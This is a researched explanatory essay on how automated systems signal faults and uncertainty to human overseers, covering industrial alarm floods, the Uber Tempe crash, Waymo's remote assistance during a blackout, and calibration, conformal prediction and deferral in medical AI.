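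The first rule is that an alarm must require a response from the operator. If nobody can write down what the operator should do, the alarm probably shouldn't exist. A message that a pump has started as planned, for example, belongs in a log. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, similarly concludes from Milford Haven that engineers should document the necessary response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor.

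Designers then rank the remaining alarms by how serious the consequences are and how little time there is to prevent them. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms have high priority, the ranking doesn't help operators decide which to handle first. Ranking also has risks, as the hidden alert on the A320 from Perth showed.

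Suppression hides alarms that follow from a fault the operator already knows about. When a pump stops, the software can show the pump alarm and hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that normally follow. But a hidden alarm might have a second, unrelated cause, such as a leaking pipe, so the rule has to specify exactly when the software may hide an alarm and when it must show it again. On flight 447, a rule of this kind silenced a true stall warning.

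The standards also set targets for the number of alarms. Under ISA-18.2, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain that many. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a plant could have about seven hours of floods a month and still meet that last target.

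The BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, exceeded that allowance in a single day. Operators there faced a flood of 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fire killed two workers on 20 September 2022, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. That is an average of about 52 every ten minutes. AIHA (2024), an association for workplace health specialists, reports a peak of 281 in ten minutes, while the board considers people able to handle no more than 10. Several operators shared the alarms, but even divided among four people, the average would have been about 13 each, which is still above that limit. The board found that the excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors in handling an overflow of naphtha, a flammable liquid.

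Investigators study plants where something went wrong, so an accident investigation is weak evidence of how ordinary plants perform. This one does show that a large refinery could still be far outside the EEMUA 191 guidance more than twenty years after it was published. The refinery's new owner has since adopted part of the guide. CSB reports that the owner now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly, and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

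### Alarms that state how likely the fault is

Even with fewer alarms, an operator still has to judge which ones to believe. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, although the software behind it often has a more detailed estimate. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, gives the operator some of that detail. Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe these systems as having three or more stages, each representing a different likelihood that the critical event is really happening.

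Suppose an ordinary alarm sounds 100 times and 30 of the alarms are true. A graded system could split the same 100 into two groups:

| Alarm | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Graded: "fault likely" | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Graded: "fault possible" | 75 | 10 | 13% |

An operator who answers 30% of the ordinary alarms at random will catch about 9 of the 30 faults. With the graded system, an operator who answers only the "likely" alarms makes fewer responses and catches 20. Because checking every alarm takes attention away from other work, the operator can then check the "possible" alarms against other data when there is time.

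But if the operator ignores the "possible" alarms, the graded system becomes an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold, and the other 10 faults go unanswered. A fair experiment therefore has to compare graded alarms with ordinary ones at both low and high thresholds. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey designed such a comparison in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, with a four-stage system, a three-stage system and two ordinary alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold.

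Zirk and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people responded in more distinct ways to a three-stage alarm than to an ordinary alarm with a low threshold, and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. But Zirk and colleagues thought that adding a fourth stage might lead users to simplify their task by treating neighbouring stages alike, which would waste the extra information.

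In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two. They had to keep up a demanding tracking task while watching for traffic conflicts, so they may have had little attention to spare for finer distinctions. The result suggests that more detail does not always help, but Wickens and Colcombe called for more research on the potential benefits of likelihood alerts.

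### Flagging doubtful forecasts of a hydrogen leak

A graded alarm shows how likely a fault is, but operators may also need to know how far to trust a forecast of what the fault will do next. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air, and an automatic emergency shutdown closes the valves at that level. The shutdown is costly, and a forecast could give operators time to avoid it by ventilating the space or slowing the fuelling.

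The system uses seven neural networks to estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and averages the results. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range for each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread, including in places without sensors. The operator sees the forecast and a map of its uncertainty. The system can recommend an action but never carries one out, and the emergency shutdown works independently of it.

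Operators may misread an uncertainty map, so Flehmig and colleagues would ideally involve them in developing the system. If that is impractical, they propose either training operators or adding a layer that flags estimates in high-uncertainty regions as potentially unreliable. They advise operators to treat high uncertainty as a reason to trigger a safety measure rather than to wait. This makes sense when the measure does little harm if unneeded, such as switching on a fan, but frequent flags could produce the same habits as frequent false alarms.

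The researchers trained and tested the system on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. One version of the forecasting model gave ranges that were too narrow and often missed the true concentration in large leaks. The version they chose gave ranges that were too wide, with the 95% ranges containing 99% of the measurements and the 50% ranges containing 88%. They consider this acceptable because underconfidence is safer than overconfidence. But the 95% ranges averaged 12.8 percentage points wide, more than three times the 4% limit. A range that wide around a forecast near the limit would cover both safe and flammable concentrations, so it would do little to help the operator decide whether to act.

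A more serious weakness is that the neural networks severely underestimate large leaks, those above 1 gram per second, because the data contain few of them. The forecasting model then treats the estimated rate as correct. If the networks estimate a large leak as medium, the forecast will draw on the many medium leaks in the data, and the map could show low concentrations with high confidence.

A second flag is meant to catch such cases by warning when the seven networks' estimates differ. But all seven were trained on the same sparse examples, so they could produce similar estimates that are all too low, just as satellite measurements with a shared error can pass a cross-check. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system could underestimate the hazard when a leak is most severe, and say it must therefore remain advisory. They did not test the flags with operators, so it is not yet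 known whether a flag would lead someone to start the ventilation or to disregard the forecast.

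## How automated cars show doubt and ask a person to take over

Control-room operators usually have minutes to respond to a signal, but a person supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not alert the operator in the driver's seat until 0.2 seconds before impact.

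### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo, used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified each object, for example as a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and predicted its path from its class and previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as this woman did.

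| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
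| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it erased the record of her sideways movement. When it did predict movement, it predicted a path along the neighbouring lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane.

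Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The design therefore relied on the operator most in the situations where it alerted her latest. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

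### Which facts could have been a signal

An alert at the start of the delay would have come a second earlier but would probably have made little difference. The operator looked up on her own about one second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after a routine alert that the automated system was disengaging. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. If the operator had again needed three seconds to respond, she would have needed an alert about five seconds before impact.

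By then the system had only slight evidence of a problem. The radar had classified the object as a vehicle and estimated its speed, while the lidar had detected an unknown object whose speed it could not determine. Over the next two and a half seconds, the object's classification kept changing. Each change was a non-conformity, since a real object does not turn from a vehicle into something else and back again. The software used each new classification but did not respond to the repeated changes.

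An operator who got an alert every time the software reclassified an object would probably learn to ignore the alerts, because objects near a road may often change class harmlessly. A more selective alert could require several changes in a short time and a position close to the car's path. The software could also use the same evidence to slow the car slightly, which would help whether or not the operator responded.

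Uber mainly repaired the decision logic. The software now keeps an object's previous positions when its class changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delays emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber ran that simulation already knowing exactly what had gone wrong in the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations.

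The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In the simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

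### The operator's inattention

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a person near the lane from 637 feet away. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, so such an operator would not have needed an alert from the car.

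The NTSB also criticised Uber for relying on one person's attention without doing enough to maintain it. People tend to stop checking automation that rarely fails, and the operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

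Uber later put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and reports the lapse to a supervisor. The system tracks the operator's attention, so it can sound the chime even when the driving software has detected nothing wrong.

### Takeover requests and continuous displays

Test operators must watch the road constantly. In conditional automation (Level 3), the driver can do something else but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound combined with a visual warning. The request is hard to miss, but it comes only after the system detects that it needs help, and the driver may not have been following the traffic.

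A continuous display instead shows the system's uncertainty throughout the journey. Drivers can start watching the road before a takeover request arrives, or even if none does. But they have to keep checking the display and decide for themselves how much uncertainty is too much.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested whether a continuous display would improve a later takeover. In a simulator, 34 drivers searched for targets on a tablet during a 20-minute motorway journey at 70 mph. The study compared a standard cockpit with one that added an animated heartbeat to the instrument display. The heartbeat rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as simulated fog thickened. Near the end, when the fog was thickest, every driver got a takeover request seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

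Drivers with the heartbeat display handled the takeover more safely. At the most dangerous moment, they were on average 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others. They also steered less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.64 metres per second squared instead of 2.45. They did not first react significantly faster (2.09 seconds against 2.36), so the benefit probably came from what they already knew about the traffic. In the 40 seconds before the request, they had shifted about a fifth of their viewing time from the tablet to the road.

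All the drivers could see the fog, but only those with the display trusted the automation less as the fog thickened. The others apparently did not connect poor visibility with poor sensor performance, or did not act on the connection. This is a good reason to tell drivers about the system's uncertainty even when they can see its cause.

But drivers who had the display also reported working harder, although the other measures of workload did not differ significantly. They completed fewer searches even in clear conditions, and before the takeover they spent about 12% of the time looking at the display. In interviews, they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubted that people would make that effort on long journeys if the car kept driving safely.

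One remedy is a display that drivers can notice without looking directly at it. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, compared such a peripheral display with the heartbeat display in another simulator experiment. The peripheral display required fewer glances and less effort, and kept the benefits for driving performance and trust.

### Vibration for an uncertain direction

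Vibration can also reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. In *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020), 14 drivers wore a belt with 16 small motors. They drove a simulated car themselves, and the belt warned them of vehicles on a collision course. A vibration on one side of the waist showed the direction of the danger and grew stronger as the time to a collision fell below nine seconds.

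The researchers also simulated sensors that could detect a distant vehicle but not its lane. In one version, the belt did not vibrate until the vehicle was within 33 metres and its lane was certain. In the other, it gave an earlier warning by sweeping the vibration back and forth across the possible directions, then vibrated in one direction once the lane was known.

Drivers generally understood the sweeping signal. In thick fog, they reported relying heavily on the belt when it gave these early warnings, but not when it gave warnings only once they were certain. At the target speed of 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres in about one second. Uber's software in Tempe involved a similar trade-off between early and certain warnings, because it located an object several seconds before it could consistently classify it. An early, vague warning may be more useful than a precise one that arrives too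 late, if it does not come too often.

The experiment tested the belt as a driving aid, so it does not show that the belt would help someone take over from an automated car. It also had few participants, and only one was a woman.

### When the display becomes another distraction

A 2024 experiment by Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues found that a continuous display can worsen a driver's attention. Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver-monitoring systems, summarises the work in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*. Drivers in a simulator watched entertaining videos on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. One design showed uncertainty as a bar beside the video, another paused the video when the automation was uncertain, and a third did both.

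Pausing the video led drivers to divide their attention between the video and the road. Combining the pauses with the bar worked better, and drivers looked up more often on their own. With the bar alone, drivers seemed to be distracted by it but ignored its prompts to check their surroundings. The designs did not differ in how usable drivers found them or how much of the video they remembered.

Differences in the displays and tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the heartbeat experiment. The heartbeat display was continuous, but its screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased, which gave drivers a reason to look at it. A film may also be harder to leave than a series of short searches. Together the experiments suggest that a continuous display works best with an occasional interruption. The 2024 experiment measured where drivers looked, so it is still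 uncertain whether the pauses would make takeovers safer.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulators let researchers put every driver through the same emergency, which would be dangerous and impractical on a road. This makes them good for comparing displays, but the size of a benefit may not carry over to real driving.

In the heartbeat experiment, the researchers set the displayed uncertainty directly from the amount of fog, so it was always accurate. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty and may show a calm heartbeat while misreading the road. Participants had also just practised emergency manoeuvres for 30 to 40 minutes, and the researchers had told them the automation could fail. Someone who has commuted for months without a takeover request would probably be less prepared. Even one failure in 20 minutes is far more than drivers should expect from a real system.

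Three papers from 2025 cover related questions. *Your Interface, Your Control* deals with adapting takeover requests to make the handover smoother, and *Uncertainty on Display* with showing an automated car's confidence to pedestrians. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* moved research on head-up displays to real roads. Inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else, is a risk for any windscreen display that appears in the driver's view of traffic.

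### Driverless taxis that ask for help

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When its software is uncertain, it can defer to a remote assistance agent by sending a question. The agent sees the situation through the car's sensors and answers. At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, agents give advice but do not directly control the car.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars added to the congestion as they waited at junctions for an answer.

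The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked Waymo how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first declined to say, citing trade secrets. Waymo (2026) gave figures in a filing three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to retrieve it.

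Some of those stops were caused by ordinary traffic rather than unanswered requests. According to Waymo, the cars had no notable problems in the first hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

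Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and the calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA cautioned that its records were not designed to measure the effects of automated vehicles and that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption. But it also believed staff had underreported incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

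### Requests against staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. That can be enough if cars rarely need help and do not all need it at once, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time.

Requests can become a problem when many arrive at once, even if the total is not very large. If all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, and each had taken an agent one minute, about 19 agents could have answered them all had they come evenly over six hours. Waymo's accounts do not give the number of requests, so the following figures are invented. They assume that 30 agents are free to help San Francisco and that each can answer one request per minute.

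| Situation | Requests per minute | Most the agents can answer per minute | Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 10 | 30 | None | Almost none |
| Power cut | 40 | 30 | 200 | Nearly 7 minutes |
| Power cut, with half the requests | 20 | 30 | None | Almost none |

During the power cut, ten more requests arrive each minute than the agents can answer, so 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the street. The refinery operators at Milford Haven also received more messages than they could handle, but an unanswered request from a car also leaves that car blocking the road.

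The stopped cars can also block one another. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, this happened with some robotaxis, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. That would be difficult if the assistance system treated each car separately.

Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests at dark traffic lights. The company also now receives an internal alert when these requests suddenly increase, so it can respond before a long queue forms. FirstEnergy had no comparable warning in 2003 when its alarm system stopped working.

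Reducing requests makes sense if agents nearly always confirm what the car was already going to do. But if they often stop a car from making a mistake, fewer requests would mean less protection. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. To judge the change, regulators would need to know how often an agent's answer differed from the car's plan.

More agents would help, but they also need a fast connection to the car. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote assistance investigation report* (2026) examined seven companies' practices, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that their network delays varied. Each company appears to decide for itself how long a delay is safe. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and half in the United States.

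The engineer Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to test them in exercises with local agencies. The city is particularly concerned about earthquakes, when fires and damaged roads could make moving stopped cars much more urgent.

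## How medical AI tells doctors which results to doubt

A doctor who uses AI to read a scan or recording is its operator, because the doctor can reject the answer before it affects the patient. Many of these tools give an answer without showing how uncertain it is. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". An experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 tested whether doctors would notice when such a tool began to fail.

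### A heart-sound AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Eighteen of them were final-year medical students, though all 48 are described in the paper as physicians. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

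The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, where guessing would have scored about 50%. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so the participants must have resisted some of its advice. But they would probably have done better without the AI. Half of them had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first judgements did not change significantly during the experiment.

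Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Having participants judge first did not help here, although it is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias. On the last ten recordings, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first also lost confidence in their initial judgements, although these remained about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

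In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they saw a good AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% without it. The order made no statistically significant difference to the overall score, but seeing the AI's opinion first did help with the final diagnosis and next steps.

The heart-sound AI failed unusually fast, and the participants had no patient to examine, but radiologists have also followed wrong advice about mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a more recent study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which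 the AI had missed a finding. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects).

### Turning scores into probabilities

Medical AI can warn a doctor by showing a probability beside each diagnosis. An image classifier gives every possible diagnosis a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the number for diagnosis i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all the diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that softmax does not guarantee that these probability-like numbers match how often the model is right.

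A common correction is temperature scaling. Engineers run the model on cases with known diagnoses that it did not see in training, and find the constant that makes the probabilities fit those cases best when they divide every raw score by it. Here is an invented example for a photograph of a skin lesion, with a constant of 2:

| Diagnosis | Raw score | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
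| Harmless mole | 4 | 84% | 63% |
| Keratosis (a harmless growth) | 2 | 11% | 23% |
| Melanoma | 1 | 4% | 14% |

Scaling doesn't change the order of the diagnoses, so the model's first choice is wrong as often as before, but the new probabilities may change the doctor's decision. Suppose that missing a melanoma does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile when the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. That makes it worthwhile at the calibrated 14% but not at the uncorrected 4%, although a mole is the most likely diagnosis in both cases.

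A model can be well calibrated across all patients but poorly calibrated for a small group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. If 950 of the patients have a common condition and 50 have a rare one, the model could be right about 880 of the common cases and only 20 of the rare ones. A doctor who trusted the 90% figure would be wrong about most patients with the rare condition.

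### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Softmax divides all the probability among the diagnoses the model was trained to recognize, even if the input makes no sense. Given a recording of traffic noise, a heart-sound classifier would have to split 100% between "normal" and "abnormal". A separate detector can check whether the input resembles the training data. Schlicker and colleagues told their participants that the AI had been trained on data from people aged 21 or under, so it would make sense to flag a recording from a 70-year-old.

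One type of detector works in four steps:

1. The neural network converts each training image into a list of numbers, called features, which it uses to classify the image.
2. For a new image, the detector measures how far its features are from those of the most similar training images.
3. Engineers measure the same distance for familiar images that the network did not train on, and set a threshold that, for example, 99% of them fall below.
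4. If a new image is above the threshold, the doctor sees a warning that the model may have no basis for its answer.

Bayesian methods, which Tomsett and colleagues also discuss, treat the network's internal settings as uncertain. Many settings may fit the training data equally well but give different answers for an image unlike any in that data, and this disagreement is the warning. Tomsett and colleagues add that showing only an explanation of the model's reasoning could mislead people in such cases, because the features of an unfamiliar image may not mean anything.

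With the threshold above, 1% of familiar images would set off the warning. If unfamiliar images are rare, most warnings will be false, as with any alarm for a rare fault.

Inputs that a medical AI does not support may be more common than they sound, because the way someone takes an image affects what the model receives. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With so few patients, chance could explain part of that range, but the review reasonably recommends checking the quality of each image and having the AI reject inputs it does not support.

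An AI can give a wrong answer even when the input is familiar. In the heart-sound experiment, the first 30 recordings were ordinary and only the AI's answers were false, so this type of detector would have flagged nothing. For the last ten, checking the sound against the visual trace could have revealed that they didn't match.

### A list that should contain the right diagnosis

Conformal prediction can turn almost any classifier's output into a short list of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital wants 90% of its lists to include the right diagnosis and has 99 calibration cases, which are past cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not train on.

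1. For each calibration case, engineers take the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is the "nonconformity score". If the model gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They multiply 90% by 100, which is the number of cases plus one. The answer is 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
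4. For a new patient, the software calculates a score for every possible diagnosis and lists those that score 0.80 or less.

A nonconformity score measures how unusual a possible diagnosis would be for a patient, given what the model has learned. Despite its name, it does not measure sensor faults or bad images. Every patient has one score for each possible diagnosis, even when all the equipment is working.

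For the skin lesion in the table, the scaled probabilities give scores of 0.37 for a mole, 0.77 for keratosis and 0.86 for melanoma. The list would include the first two and leave out melanoma, although its 14% chance was enough to justify a biopsy. The method doesn't account for how dangerous a diagnosis is, and the list doesn't show which entry is more likely. The hospital could choose a higher coverage, but the lists would get longer. With 99 calibration cases, the highest useful coverage is 99%, because above that the method has to list every diagnosis.

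The guarantee is Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new case, Y is its correct diagnosis, C(X) is the list and α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. It holds if the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new patient's score for the correct diagnosis, ranked with the 99 old scores, is then equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it does not exceed the threshold and the correct diagnosis is on the list. This is true even for a poor classifier, but its lists will need to be long.

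The 90% is an average over cases and does not apply to each patient. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have clear images, and the lists include the right diagnosis for 855 of them. The other 100 have blurred images, and the lists include the right diagnosis for only 45. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but it is 95% for patients with clear images and 45% for those with blurred ones. Hullman and colleagues point out that some medical papers wrongly describe conformal lists as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. Engineers can set separate thresholds for groups they define in advance, such as age bands, but this takes more data.

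The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With any one set of 99 cases, the true coverage will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. A larger set would reduce that difference.

A change of patients or scanners can invalidate the guarantee, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If a new scanner produces noisier images, the model may give correct diagnoses lower probabilities, which raises their scores. If only 78% of those scores were 0.80 or less, the lists would omit the right diagnosis for 22% of patients, while the stated error rate would still be 10%. The hospital could recalibrate, but it would first have to collect confirmed cases from the new scanner.

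Conformal prediction can work as intended when conditions stay the same. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* calibrated a model for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients, and its error rate on test data was close to the chosen one. However, a list of possible classes can include the true one as often as intended and still not be useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists from three conformal methods with the labels several experts had given the same cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

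### Leaving the difficult cases to a doctor

The more of its uncertain cases a system defers to a doctor, the fewer errors it makes on those it keeps. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulated this with a model that was 92.4% accurate on all cases. Its accuracy rose to 95.1% when it deferred the most uncertain 10%, and to 98.2% when it deferred 20%. For 1,000 lesions, those percentages mean:

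| Cases deferred | Cases the model answers | Model's errors | Errors it would have made on the deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 76 | 0 |
| 100 | 900 | 44 | 32 |
| 200 | 800 | 14 | 62 |

The improvement to 98.2% is in the model's results alone, since no doctors took part in the simulation. Someone still has to diagnose the 200 deferred lesions, which the model found hardest. If dermatologists got 10% of them wrong, total errors would fall from 76 to 34. If they struggled as much as the model did and got 31% wrong, the total would be 76, the same as without deferral.

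Deferral also requires the system's confidence to be lower on difficult cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three general-purpose models to rate their confidence from one to five on 318 cases. The average was between 4.1 and 4.2 and barely changed with how difficult dermatologists had found the case, so a rule that referred low-confidence cases would not have caught the difficult ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research showing that models rarely abstain when abstaining matters clinically. It also cites evidence that deferral can harm patients with under-represented conditions when confidence is poorly calibrated for those conditions, even if it looks well calibrated overall.

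A Dutch study tested deferral on more than 40,000 past breast screening exams. If the AI was confident, it would decide alone whether to recall a woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists would read her mammogram as usual. This rule would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025) reports that the researchers tested eight measures of uncertainty. All the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, as *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* notes, so the same confidence threshold might not suit another clinic.

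The AI made some errors in cases classed as certain. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman with an early form of breast cancer. The AI would not have recalled her, and the rule classed her case as certain. One of the two radiologists had also rated the breast normal, and the programme recalled her only after a further review.

Deferral is partly a way of assigning decisions, because the threshold determines whether a machine or a doctor decides each patient's case. In the Dutch scheme, no radiologist would see the cases the AI was confident about, so nobody would know how uncertain it still was about them. Sending the other cases to radiologists would signal uncertainty only if the radiologists knew that the AI had been uncertain about those cases. The radiologists in the study read the mammograms before the researchers applied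 the rule, so the results do not show how this knowledge would affect them.

### Three zones for mammograms

In a newer approach, a radiologist reads every mammogram and the system marks how far to rely on the AI. Researchers presented it at the RSNA's 2026 annual meeting. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

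| Measure | No AI | Standard AI | AI with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value (share of negative results that are correct) | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

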